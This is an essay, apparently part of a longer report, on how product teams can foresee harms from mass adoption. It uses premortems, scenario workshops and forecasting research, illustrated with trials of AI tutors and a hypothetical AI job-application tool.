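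One likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor, even though it was one click away. In the second year, 96% tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

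An ordinary premortem would have served this team best, since "students ignored it" is among the first failures anyone would list. But foreseeing the problem would not have told the team how to fix it. When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it.

The other trial at first looks like a clear case of harmful success. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland had built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and that its provost wanted evidence before releasing it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all.

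*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports its results. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. About 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The harmful-success prompt might have produced almost exactly these answers.

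But heavy use can't explain the drop, because hardly any students used the tutor heavily. According to the full paper, quoted by Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session, so roughly 9% came back for a second. If the tutor had harmed only its users, and 15% of students in the same-course sections used it, their grades would need to have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. That would take a student from the middle of the class to around the bottom 1%. L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a commentary hostile to AI in schools, adds that grades fell even among students who never used the tutor.

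Something else must account for most of the difference. Students may have taken an official AI tool as a sign that using AI was acceptable, and they had other AI tools to turn to. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than 2,379 individual students, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the result. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks it would be reasonable to dismiss the findings because students used the tool so little. The provost told Palmer that the study had no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026), and the university has held back the wider release.

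Few students adopted the tutor, and according to Bartanen only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. The fall in grades, whatever its cause, was therefore not a result of the tutor's success. If the tutor did harm by changing what students considered acceptable, it did so while hardly anyone used it. All three prompts could easily miss such a harm, since a team that imagined an unpopular tutor would probably have assumed it was harmless.

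The Maryland trial also shows how easily a team could overrate its foresight. If the developers had written "students let the tutor do their thinking" before the trial, they could have taken the lower grades as proof they were right, and they would have learned otherwise only from the usage records. Anyone who scores a list of imagined harms against later events should check how each harm came about as well as whether it occurred.

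A better example of harmful success is a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low summarise. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. The students used the model because it helped them, and it did what they asked. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. When Khanmigo launched in 2023, Khan Academy had already designed it to withhold answers because of concerns that chatbots would do students' work for them. So developers can foresee at least the more obvious harms of success without being specially prompted to look for them.

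The harm is also not inevitable. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students over three semesters, instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and their students did better in supervised, in-person exams. A team using a harmful-success prompt starts by assuming that harm occurred, so it could explain the harm just as convincingly for a tool that turns out to help.

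A team should divide its time between the prompts based partly on how likely its product is to catch on. A company adding a feature to an app with hundreds of millions of users can almost take wide use for granted, but a university launching a new study aid should probably spend most of the meeting on why students might ignore it.

### Cards that ask about mass adoption

Designers were asking about the effects of success well before these trials. Artefact's *The Tarot Cards of Tech* is a free deck of twelve cards that the design firm publishes for teams to bring to a brainstorm or meeting. The deck was public by May 2018, when a short blog post, *The Tarot Cards Of Tech* (2018), recommended its questions to anyone building new technology.

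Several of the cards deal directly with scale. One question on the Smash Hit card is "What happens when 100 million people use your product?", which should prompt a team to think about proportional harms. The next question, about how a community might change if 80% of its residents used the product, should prompt the team to think about aggregate harms.

The Radio Star card has the question "Who or what disappears if your product is successful?" For the AI tutor, the answers might include human tutors, study groups and the student questions that help a teacher see which part of a lesson nobody understood. The Siren card is about what using the product "too much" would look like, which would have been useful to consider when designing infinite scroll. The BFFs card is about whether the product fills a role that a person used to fill.

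Unlike a harmful-success prompt, these questions leave open whether harm has occurred. A team can answer the Smash Hit card by saying that 100 million people would be better at maths. Leaving this open may keep people from inventing harms, and Artefact also wants teams to use the cards to find chances to do good. But the team loses the certainty that Klein considered important. The deck also covers much more than success. The Big Bad Wolf card is about what a "bad actor" could do with the product, and the Scandal card is about the worst headline the team can imagine. A team that drew only those two might spend the whole meeting on misuse and faults.

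Artefact describes the cards' purpose and asks users to write in about their experiences, but its page mentions no test of whether the cards help teams foresee anything.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no well-known controlled test of a harmful-success prompt either, though an obscure one may exist. Neither Keysor and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues included such a prompt. The case for using one depends on the argument about wording and on indirect evidence from experiments with other prompts.

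A direct test would need at least three groups. One would do a standard premortem, another would get the harmful-success prompt, and a third would answer a plain question about what harm wide adoption could cause. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from treating the harm as certain or merely from mentioning it. A longer list of success-driven harms would prove little, because the prompt asks for such harms. Researchers would have to check whether people named harms that occurred, and count the false alarms.

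Researchers could learn which harms occurred from finished trials of real products whose results are not yet public, so that nobody could answer from memory. They should include products that did no harm. The experiment need not be large if people work alone. If 20% of people name the real harm after a standard premortem and 40% do so after a harmful-success prompt, about 80 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Product trials could not reveal very rare harms, or those that appear only when most of a country uses the product.

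## Scenario workshops: how they change expert judgement

A scenario workshop gives people several detailed futures, whereas a premortem gives them one sentence about the future and leaves them to fill in the rest. Before releasing a product, a company could include a future in which nearly everyone has it, then ask participants whether they would still release it.

The most realistic experiments on such workshops come from freight transport, where a successful product has already had an effect that few people would have foreseen. Caplice and Phadnis (2013), in *Project NCHRP 20-83(1) Final Report*, recall that in 1956 Malcolm McLean shipped 58 metal containers from Newark to Houston to avoid congested highways. The containers worked, and once ports and shippers around the world had adopted them, they also helped make it economical to move factories overseas.

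### Inside a freight workshop

Caplice and Phadnis were part of an MIT team that ran six workshops for US planning agencies in 2010 and 2011. The agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years.

To build the scenarios, the team invited 60 practitioners to a symposium, where they listed forces that might change how freight moves. It then asked a wider group of people in the industry how likely 20 such forces were and how much each would matter. Trends that were almost certain to continue, such as an ageing population, went into every scenario. To make the scenarios differ, the team combined two forces that could go either way:

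| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **High global trade** | Global Marketplace: open markets and volatile prices | One World Order: an international body regulates the use of resources |
| **Low global trade** | Millions of Markets: regions make most of what they need with new technology | Naftástique!: countries trade mainly within regional blocs |

The people surveyed had rated the widespread adoption of cheap small-batch manufacturing as both unlikely and unimportant. The team still made it a main part of the Millions of Markets scenario, reasoning that forces experts dismiss can be blind spots. If it had kept only the forces the industry took seriously, it might have lost the scenario that depended most on mass adoption of a new technology.

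*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments run in three of the workshops. The participants included owners of freight carriers, transport executives from large companies and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, spreading the types of organisation evenly across the scenarios, and sent them a brochure describing it.

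On the day of the workshop, 10 to 15 experts met to discuss each scenario. They watched a mock newscast dated November 2, 2037 and talked about what the region would need in that world. Each expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, vetoed at least one as wasteful, and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, the groups came together, watched the newscasts from all the scenarios, compared their verdicts and answered the questionnaire a third time.

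### How far the experts moved

In Study I, at a state transportation department, Phadnis and colleagues compared 343 pairs of expert judgements, with one judgement in each pair made before the workshop and the other after the afternoon session. In 55.1% of the pairs, the expert had changed either the recommendation or their confidence in it. In Study II, at an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 pairs changed, but average confidence was almost the same before (0.811) and after (0.814), on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty).

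Experts can change their advice while their overall confidence stays the same. In Study I, "no" votes rose from 69 to 94, while the share of answers that experts considered highly certain stayed at 46%. An agency that tracked only confidence would have concluded that the workshop made no difference.

Experts also tended to change their judgements in the direction that suited their own scenario. In Study II, they had changed 288 of 404 judgements by the second questionnaire, before the groups had discussed their work with each other. Overall, 47% of these changes favoured the investment and 53% went against it. The share in favour was 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the share against was 69% when the group had found it wasteful.

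These are shifts of about 16 percentage points, so plenty of experts moved the other way. Phadnis and colleagues report both shifts as significant at the 0.001 level, but a binomial test on their counts gives a weaker p-value of roughly 0.01. Even that test assumes the judgements are independent, although a few dozen people made all of them.

Still, the direction of the shift is a little worrying. The questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general, and each expert had read a scenario assigned at random, so reading Naftástique! gave an expert no evidence that trade would collapse. A story may remind an expert of a real advantage of a railway line, which would be a good reason to think better of the line. It may also just make one future easier to picture than the others. The afternoon session should have corrected some of this, but the paper reports the direction of change only for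 the morning.

In both studies, experts who had been most certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements, while less certain judgements changed about twice as often. The scale explains part of the difference, because someone who is already completely sure of a "yes" can't become more favourable. Even so, a workshop may be less likely to sway an executive who has already made up their mind about a launch.

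In Study III, held at a federal agency, 27 experts chose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from building specific projects to just allocating money to that type. Before the workshop, the experts chose the least flexible strategy 65.2% of the time. Afterwards, they chose it half the time, and they chose the second most flexible strategy 23.1% of the time, up from 12.3%.

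For an AI developer, the flexible strategy might be to release a feature in stages, or to keep the ability to switch it off. This is especially valuable against aggregate harms, which a small trial can't reveal. Half of the experts' answers still favoured the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought the condition of American infrastructure was so poor that it needed immediate investment. A company racing a competitor might feel a similar urgency.

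### What a control group would have added

The agencies wanted to use every expert's advice, so Phadnis and colleagues could not set some experts aside as a control group. Such a group might have spent the day discussing the same investments without scenarios.

Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. People who answer the same question twice, several days apart, often pick a slightly different point on a scale, and both studies counted this as a changed judgement. Study II used a finer scale than Study I and recorded more changes, as one would expect if part of the change was noise. Experts also spent hours listening to one another, which could have changed their minds without the newscasts and brochures. So neither the figures of 55.1% and 69.5% nor the move towards flexibility can be read as the effect of scenarios.

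Without a control group, it is also impossible to tell whether the scenarios affected experts' confidence, which stayed level. If a day of ordinary discussion makes experts more confident, the scenarios may have held their confidence down.

The evidence that experts' judgements moved towards their assigned scenario is stronger, because experts in different scenarios serve as comparisons for one another. Random noise would not favour the investments that suited each group's scenario. But the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as suitable. If one group included a persuasive railway executive, that person could have raised both the group's vote for a rail line and its members' private opinions of it. The design therefore can't fully separate the influence of the scenario from that of colleagues.

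### Why the student experiments disagree

Earlier experiments on students had reached conflicting conclusions about confidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios change the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the participants were MBA students who worked on strategic issues they chose themselves, such as a company's market share. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure of the numbers.

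In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence compared with reading one.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of confidence. Schoemaker measured the width of a range, Kuhn and Sniezek measured how sure people felt about a forecast, and Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in a recommendation. Kuhn and Sniezek treated uncertainty separately and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect it. Uncertainty and confidence can rise together. For example, a product manager might widen a forecast from 10–20 million users to 5–100 million and feel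 more confident in it after thinking about why the number could be so high or so low.

Familiarity with the topic may also matter. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the MBA students knew their topics better than Kuhn and Sniezek's undergraduates, who forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago. A story gives someone with few ideas about a topic a reason to expect something, but it may give someone who already has a firm expectation a reason to doubt it. In the freight workshops, some experts read stories that supported their views and others read stories that challenged them, so gains and losses in confidence could have cancelled out. The results may also differ because Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not. An experiment that varied these features one at a time could show which of them explain the difference.

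In the more recent experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who had seen a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. A cheerful future apparently looks more cheerful beside a gloomy one, so a team that pairs a best case with a worst case may end up with two exaggerated pictures. Whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate is a separate question.

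People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker argues that scenarios use it to counteract overconfidence, because a vivid story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise ignore. But the error could also make them take that future too seriously, particularly if they read only one scenario.

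### Effects on how people decide

Scenarios may be more useful for changing how people approach a decision than for changing how confident they feel. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. For example, a release committee might approve a feature that "99.9% of users enjoy safely" but reject one that "harms one user in a thousand". At 500 million users, both descriptions mean 500,000 people harmed. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated this quality themselves.

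Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people at ten organisations before and after scenario projects. On a five-point scale, participants rated their decision-making as more intuitive afterwards (4.02, up from 2.91) and less rational (2.71, down from 3.78). They also reported relying more on other people's advice, avoiding decisions less often and making fewer snap decisions.

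Bodin and colleagues welcome the move to intuition because they associate the rational style with a search for one best answer. But the questionnaire measured that style with statements such as those about making decisions "in a logical and systematic way" and double-checking sources. Few companies would want less of either just before a release. The study is also poor evidence that the workshops caused the change. The 44 volunteers in the comparison group averaged only 2.97 for rational style at the start, so the groups differed before anyone wrote a scenario. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the facilitators wanted.

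*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), a newer laboratory study, measured what people did in a business simulation where they had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. That fits the stubbornness of the most confident freight experts, and suggests that a company with a string of popular products may be among the hardest to help.

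### Who chooses the scenarios

If people's judgements move towards the scenario in front of them, whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over what they conclude. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios. One of them, a deregulated and globalised world, convinced them to buy a chain of more than 3,500 retail stores in 2001.

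The freight workshops also show how easily a set of scenarios can put some investments at a disadvantage, even if nobody is biased against them. Across the six workshops, experts gave the lowest priority to "gateways" such as ports, airports and border crossings, except in the Global Marketplace scenario, where they considered gateways extremely important. The Georgia workshop was small, so it used only three scenarios and left out Global Marketplace. Its list of investments included two seaports and an airport, which were therefore not judged in the scenario most favourable to them.

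A developer could make the same mistake with mass adoption. Suppose a company is about to release an AI tool that writes job applications, and tests the decision against three scenarios: a recession, a strict privacy law and a free rival product. The tool helps its users in each one. The freight teams called an investment "robust" if it was useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none, and the release appears to meet that standard.

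In a fourth scenario, nine in ten applicants use the tool. Employers receive far more applications, all equally polished, so they stop reading them and hire people they already know. The tool still works as intended, but most applicants are worse off. This one bad outcome is enough to remove the "robust" label, and the company would not have found it with the original three scenarios.

Caplice and Phadnis advise organisers who don't have enough people for four groups to drop the Global Marketplace scenario first, because participants found it the most similar to the present. That makes sense if the aim is to stretch people's imagination. But for a company with hundreds of millions of users, wide adoption is the familiar future because it is already in the business plan. By the same reasoning, the company would drop the scenario it needs for finding harms caused by success. It is safer to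 make adoption one of the two forces that define the scenarios, ranging from a few enthusiasts to nearly everyone, so that two of the four futures include mass adoption.

In 2010, the networking company Cisco published four scenarios for the future of the internet, which Caplice and Phadnis summarise. One of them, Bursting at the Seams, described an internet that had become "a victim of its own success", with more demand than the networks could carry. Cisco's team identified eight possible combinations of three uncertain forces and chose four because they were novel and different from one another, not because they were likely.

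The person choosing the scenarios can also bias the verdict against a release by writing a mass-adoption scenario so bleak that it allows only one answer. One precaution is to describe how widely people use the product and let the participants work out the consequences. A title can also influence them. "The End of Hiring", for example, would give participants a conclusion before they had worked out the consequences themselves. The MIT team originally called Millions of Markets "Technology Savior", but changed the name after three workshops because the original name fixed people's attention on technology.

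The MIT team had planned to train the agencies to run the workshops themselves, but found that participants trusted outsiders more. Some agencies said people would suspect staff who led the discussion of steering it towards projects they already favoured. A product team that picks its own scenarios invites the same suspicion. The choice will also matter outside the company, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to develop risk scenarios.

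## Scenarios and forecast accuracy

In the freight workshops, experts tended to move towards the scenario they had read. Nobody could check whether this made them more accurate, because the questions concerned the next 30 years. A forecasting tournament allows that check because its organisers ask many people the same questions about the near future, wait for the outcomes, and score everyone.

The evidence on whether scenarios improve forecasts is mixed. Forecasters in a large tournament did a little better after a short course in scenario thinking. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through detailed futures, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%, and the better forecasters became less accurate.

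### Scoring a forecast

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the original Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors for all possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, this is twice the squared error used in the earlier launch examples, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so gives a 10% chance that it won't happen.

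- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

One confident miss adds as much to a forecaster's total penalty as 81 confident hits. Under the formula given earlier, forecasters still do best on average by giving the probabilities they believe rather than more cautious ones. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.50.

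The researchers averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, which rewarded people for being right early. If someone said 60% for 40 days and 90% for the next 20, and the event then happened, they would score 0.32 a day for the first 40 days and 0.02 a day for the last 20, for an average of 0.22.

### A 45-minute course in scenarios

The tournament began in 2011. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored it, and five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. Mellers and colleagues belonged to one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which built randomised experiments into its entry.

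In the first year, 1,593 people submitted forecasts through the group's survey website, and the researchers scored them on 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree. They earned $150 for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy, but a leader board gave them a reason to be accurate.

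The researchers randomly assigned each forecaster to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In the scenario course, forecasters learned to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. They also learned to avoid mistakes such as predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1.

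The probability course involved less imagination. It taught forecasters to look for a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in them. They also learned to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, extend existing trends, and watch for overconfidence.

People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training (reported as p < 0.001), and people with probability training were more accurate still (p = 0.026 for the difference between the courses). Mellers and colleagues also report scores for different stages of the time a question was open. The table shows these scores averaged with equal weight across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and people who worked in teams.

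| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved forecasts modestly in the first week. On yes-or-no questions, the gain was about the same as going from being right 69% of the time to 73%, with the forecaster's stated confidence matching their accuracy in both cases. By the middle weeks, this gain had almost vanished, while the gain from probability training lasted.

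That pattern makes sense if scenarios mainly help people when they have little news to go on. It would also be mildly encouraging for developers, whose position before a release is more like the first week than the last. But Mellers and colleagues did not report a separate test of scenario training at each stage, and people chose which questions to answer, so the pattern could be partly chance.

In the last week of a question, teamwork improved accuracy more than either course did. Untrained people scored 0.31 when they worked alone and 0.22 in teams. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning to one another, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate.

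The Good Judgment Project later analysed all four years of the tournament. Its first-year analysis covered 384 forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions. Those with scenario training scored 11% better than untrained forecasters and those with probability training 10% better, but the difference between the two was not significant. So it isn't clear that probability training is better, although it did better in the larger sample.

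Trained forecasters remained more accurate in the next three years, by 12%, 6% and 7%. From the second year, the group taught both kinds of material in a single course, so we can learn little about scenarios from these figures. In the fourth year, the group asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Using comparison classes was associated with better accuracy. Watching for wildcard scenarios, another of the principles, had no significant association with accuracy. Forecasters may have picked different principles for easy and hard questions, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons.

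### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over almost 20 years and sorted the experts by their style of thinking. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and are quick to criticise their own, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

Tetlock also had some of the experts do scenario exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Consultants offer such exercises as a remedy for overconfidence, so hedgehogs should have had the most to gain.

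Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When the experts answered the basic question, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many detailed futures that combined separatist election results, a referendum outcome, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony. When the experts gave each future its own probability, the total rose to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

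LeCompte's review of the book's chapters, which is also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the exercise of imagining a future also raised the probability experts gave it more when it involved change than when things stayed as they were. A release team might expect the same bias, since every harm caused by a product's success involves change.

Hedgehogs tended to dismiss any scenario that didn't fit their theories, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that their accuracy stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate. The usual remedy is to have people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 1, but Collins notes that after this adjustment the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

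The adjustment may not help, at least in its simplest form, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, the expert's probabilities add up to 90% for the futures in which it stays together and 68% for those in which it breaks up, for a total of 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 43%, more than double the first estimate, without any new evidence. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score would have worsened from 0.08 to 0.37.

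The drop in accuracy is less certain than the inflated totals. A total of 158% for mutually exclusive outcomes is a mistake whatever happens, but measured accuracy depends on how events turn out. LeCompte describes the evidence for the drop as limited, and it comes from two subjects on which events favoured people who expected little change. In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If a few more had voted yes, the foxes might have looked far-sighted.

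Experts make the same mistake about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics to imagine how history could have gone differently. Many were surprised by what they came to consider possible. But the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many of them.

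Scenario training may have helped in the tournament partly because the course, which Tetlock helped develop, warned against the two mistakes his experts had made: predicting too much change and letting probabilities add up to more than 1. The tournament forecasters also had to answer only the question they were given, whereas Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to every branch. The warnings may have helped more than imagining new futures did, but testing this would require another group that received only the warnings.

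### Why a described outcome seems likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for inflated totals. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, "death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description more likely.

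In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. Suppose "the launch does serious harm" has a support of 1 and "the launch does no serious harm" has a support of 4. The judged probability of harm is 1/5, or 20%. If someone lists several ways the harm could come about, people think of evidence they had overlooked, and the support for harm might rise to 2. The judged probability is then 2/6, or 33%. Listing ways for the launch to go well has the opposite effect. If that raised the support for "no serious harm" from 4 to 8 and left the support for harm at 1, the judged probability of harm would fall to 11%.

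The unpacking effect is the tendency to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole event. It can be hard to notice because, according to support theory, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite still add up to 100%. If a team estimates a 33% chance of harm and a 67% chance of no harm, checking the sum won't reveal the effect. The inflated total appears only when the team judges three or more possibilities separately.

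Unpacking sometimes improves an estimate. Someone who has forgotten about drowning should raise their estimate when reminded of it. Similarly, a team that has never thought about how employers or teachers might react to its product may well underestimate the harm at first.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. This is harder to justify than the effect of an unpacked list, which leads people to consider more possibilities. The steps a scenario writer adds to make a future believable also make it less probable, because fewer futures match the story. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33% chance.

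People may also think an outcome is more likely because they have explained how it could happen. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that they were then more confident it was true. In his account, they temporarily assume it is true and look at how well it fits the evidence, without looking at how well the alternatives fit. Any task that has people treat a possibility as true should therefore make them more confident in it.

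A premortem is a task of this kind, so Koehler's account offers another reason why students became less confident in the swine flu plan after doing one. Treating a harm as certain may still be a good way to think of possible causes. It becomes a problem when the same people also estimate the harm's likelihood in the same meeting.

### One harm, four stories

Before a scenario exercise, the team behind the AI tool that writes job applications estimates a 20% chance that the tool will leave most applicants worse off. During the exercise, the team thinks of four ways this could happen and estimates the chance that each will be the main cause.

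| Main cause of the harm | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Employers stop reading applications and hire people they know | 15% |
| Employers replace applications with long, unpaid tests | 12% |
| Everyone applies for hundreds of jobs, so each vacancy takes months to fill | 10% |
| Job sites start charging a fee for each application | 8% |
| **Total** | **45%** |

Only one cause can be the main one, so the four chances can't add up to more than the chance of the harm, and the team's estimates contradict each other. If the team had asked only whether each thing would happen, its estimates might have been consistent. Employers could both hire people they know and set tests, and with enough overlap, four such chances could add up to 45% even if the chance that at least one happens is 20%.

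The contradiction matters if the team uses its estimate to decide whether to release the tool. If delaying is worthwhile once the harm is more than 25% likely, the team should release the tool based on its first answer but delay it based on the total.

The team can't determine by logic alone which number is closer to the truth. The four stories may have reminded the team of real dangers, or their vividness may have made each seem likelier than it was. Saying 45% when the true chance is 20% increases the expected Brier score by the same amount as saying 20% when the true chance is 45%.

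For balance, the team could also unpack the ways the launch does no such harm. It might give 30% to hardly anyone using the tool, 35% to employers coping with the extra applications, and 25% to applicants finding suitable jobs faster. These add up to 90%, which with the 45% for harm makes 135%. After rescaling, the chance of harm is 45/135, or 33%. Two more harmless scenarios would have lowered it further. The result depends partly on how many scenarios the team happened to write on each side, though more elaborate statistical corrections exist.

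The tournament suggests that the team could estimate the chance of harm from a reference class, such as earlier tools that made applying for jobs much easier, and keep the four stories as a list of things to prevent or watch for. There may be only a handful of such tools, and perhaps none spread as widely as an AI tool could. Even so, a rough rate based on them wouldn't rise each time somebody thought of another story.

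### Overconfidence and a two-minute correction

The opposite worry is that experts are already too sure of themselves, and that a few vivid stories would help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public dataset on this from national security officials. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 judgements about whether statements were true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, and some were forecasts.

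Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Friedman uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, on which answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, so most of them would have done better that way. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

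Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whichever statement they were asked to judge. For 280 questions, some officials saw one version and others saw its opposite, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. This is evidence against support theory, which predicts a total of 100% when there are only two possibilities. It also means that a team can overestimate a harm before writing any stories, just because it was asked whether the harm would happen, not whether it wouldn't.

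Friedman randomly selected some officials to read a page about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began. It included how often those participants' judgements had been right and the fact that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read the page spent an average of two minutes on it and scored better (0.274) than those who hadn't read it (0.291). Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution.

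The trained officials still did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. They also took the survey right after reading the page, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts. But a company could cheaply copy the method by showing staff how often its own past predictions came true before asking them for new ones. Scenario exercises may also make people less certain, but they do it by making particular futures seem more likely, which this kind of feedback doesn't do.

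A harm that a developer judges at 10% doesn't necessarily have the 32% chance that Friedman's figures might suggest. The officials saw a mixture of true and false statements, and one version of each paired question was normally true. But a list of imagined harms may consist mostly of things that never happen. The right correction depends on how often the harms on such lists occur, which few companies have recorded.

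### From tournament questions to release harms

The tournament's organisers chose the questions, so the forecasters didn't have to do the hardest part of foreseeing a harm, which is thinking to ask about it. The organisers asked them about Berlusconi's future, for example, and set a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. A tournament in 2006 could have measured how well people predicted the hours that users would spend scrolling, but only if someone had thought to ask. The tournament results therefore bear on how a team rates the harms on its list, and hardly at all on whether the list includes the right harms.

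The questions were also open for only 102 days on average, and never for much more than a year, so forecasters got frequent feedback and could revise their forecasts as news came in. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made early in that period, and about 90% of the time when made near its end. A developer can also revise its forecasts after a release, but by then many people may already depend on the product.

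Even a sensible forecast can score badly on a single question. One first-year question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes occur in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams were better forecasters overall, but showing this took many questions, and a company may have only a few major releases a year on which to judge its forecasts.

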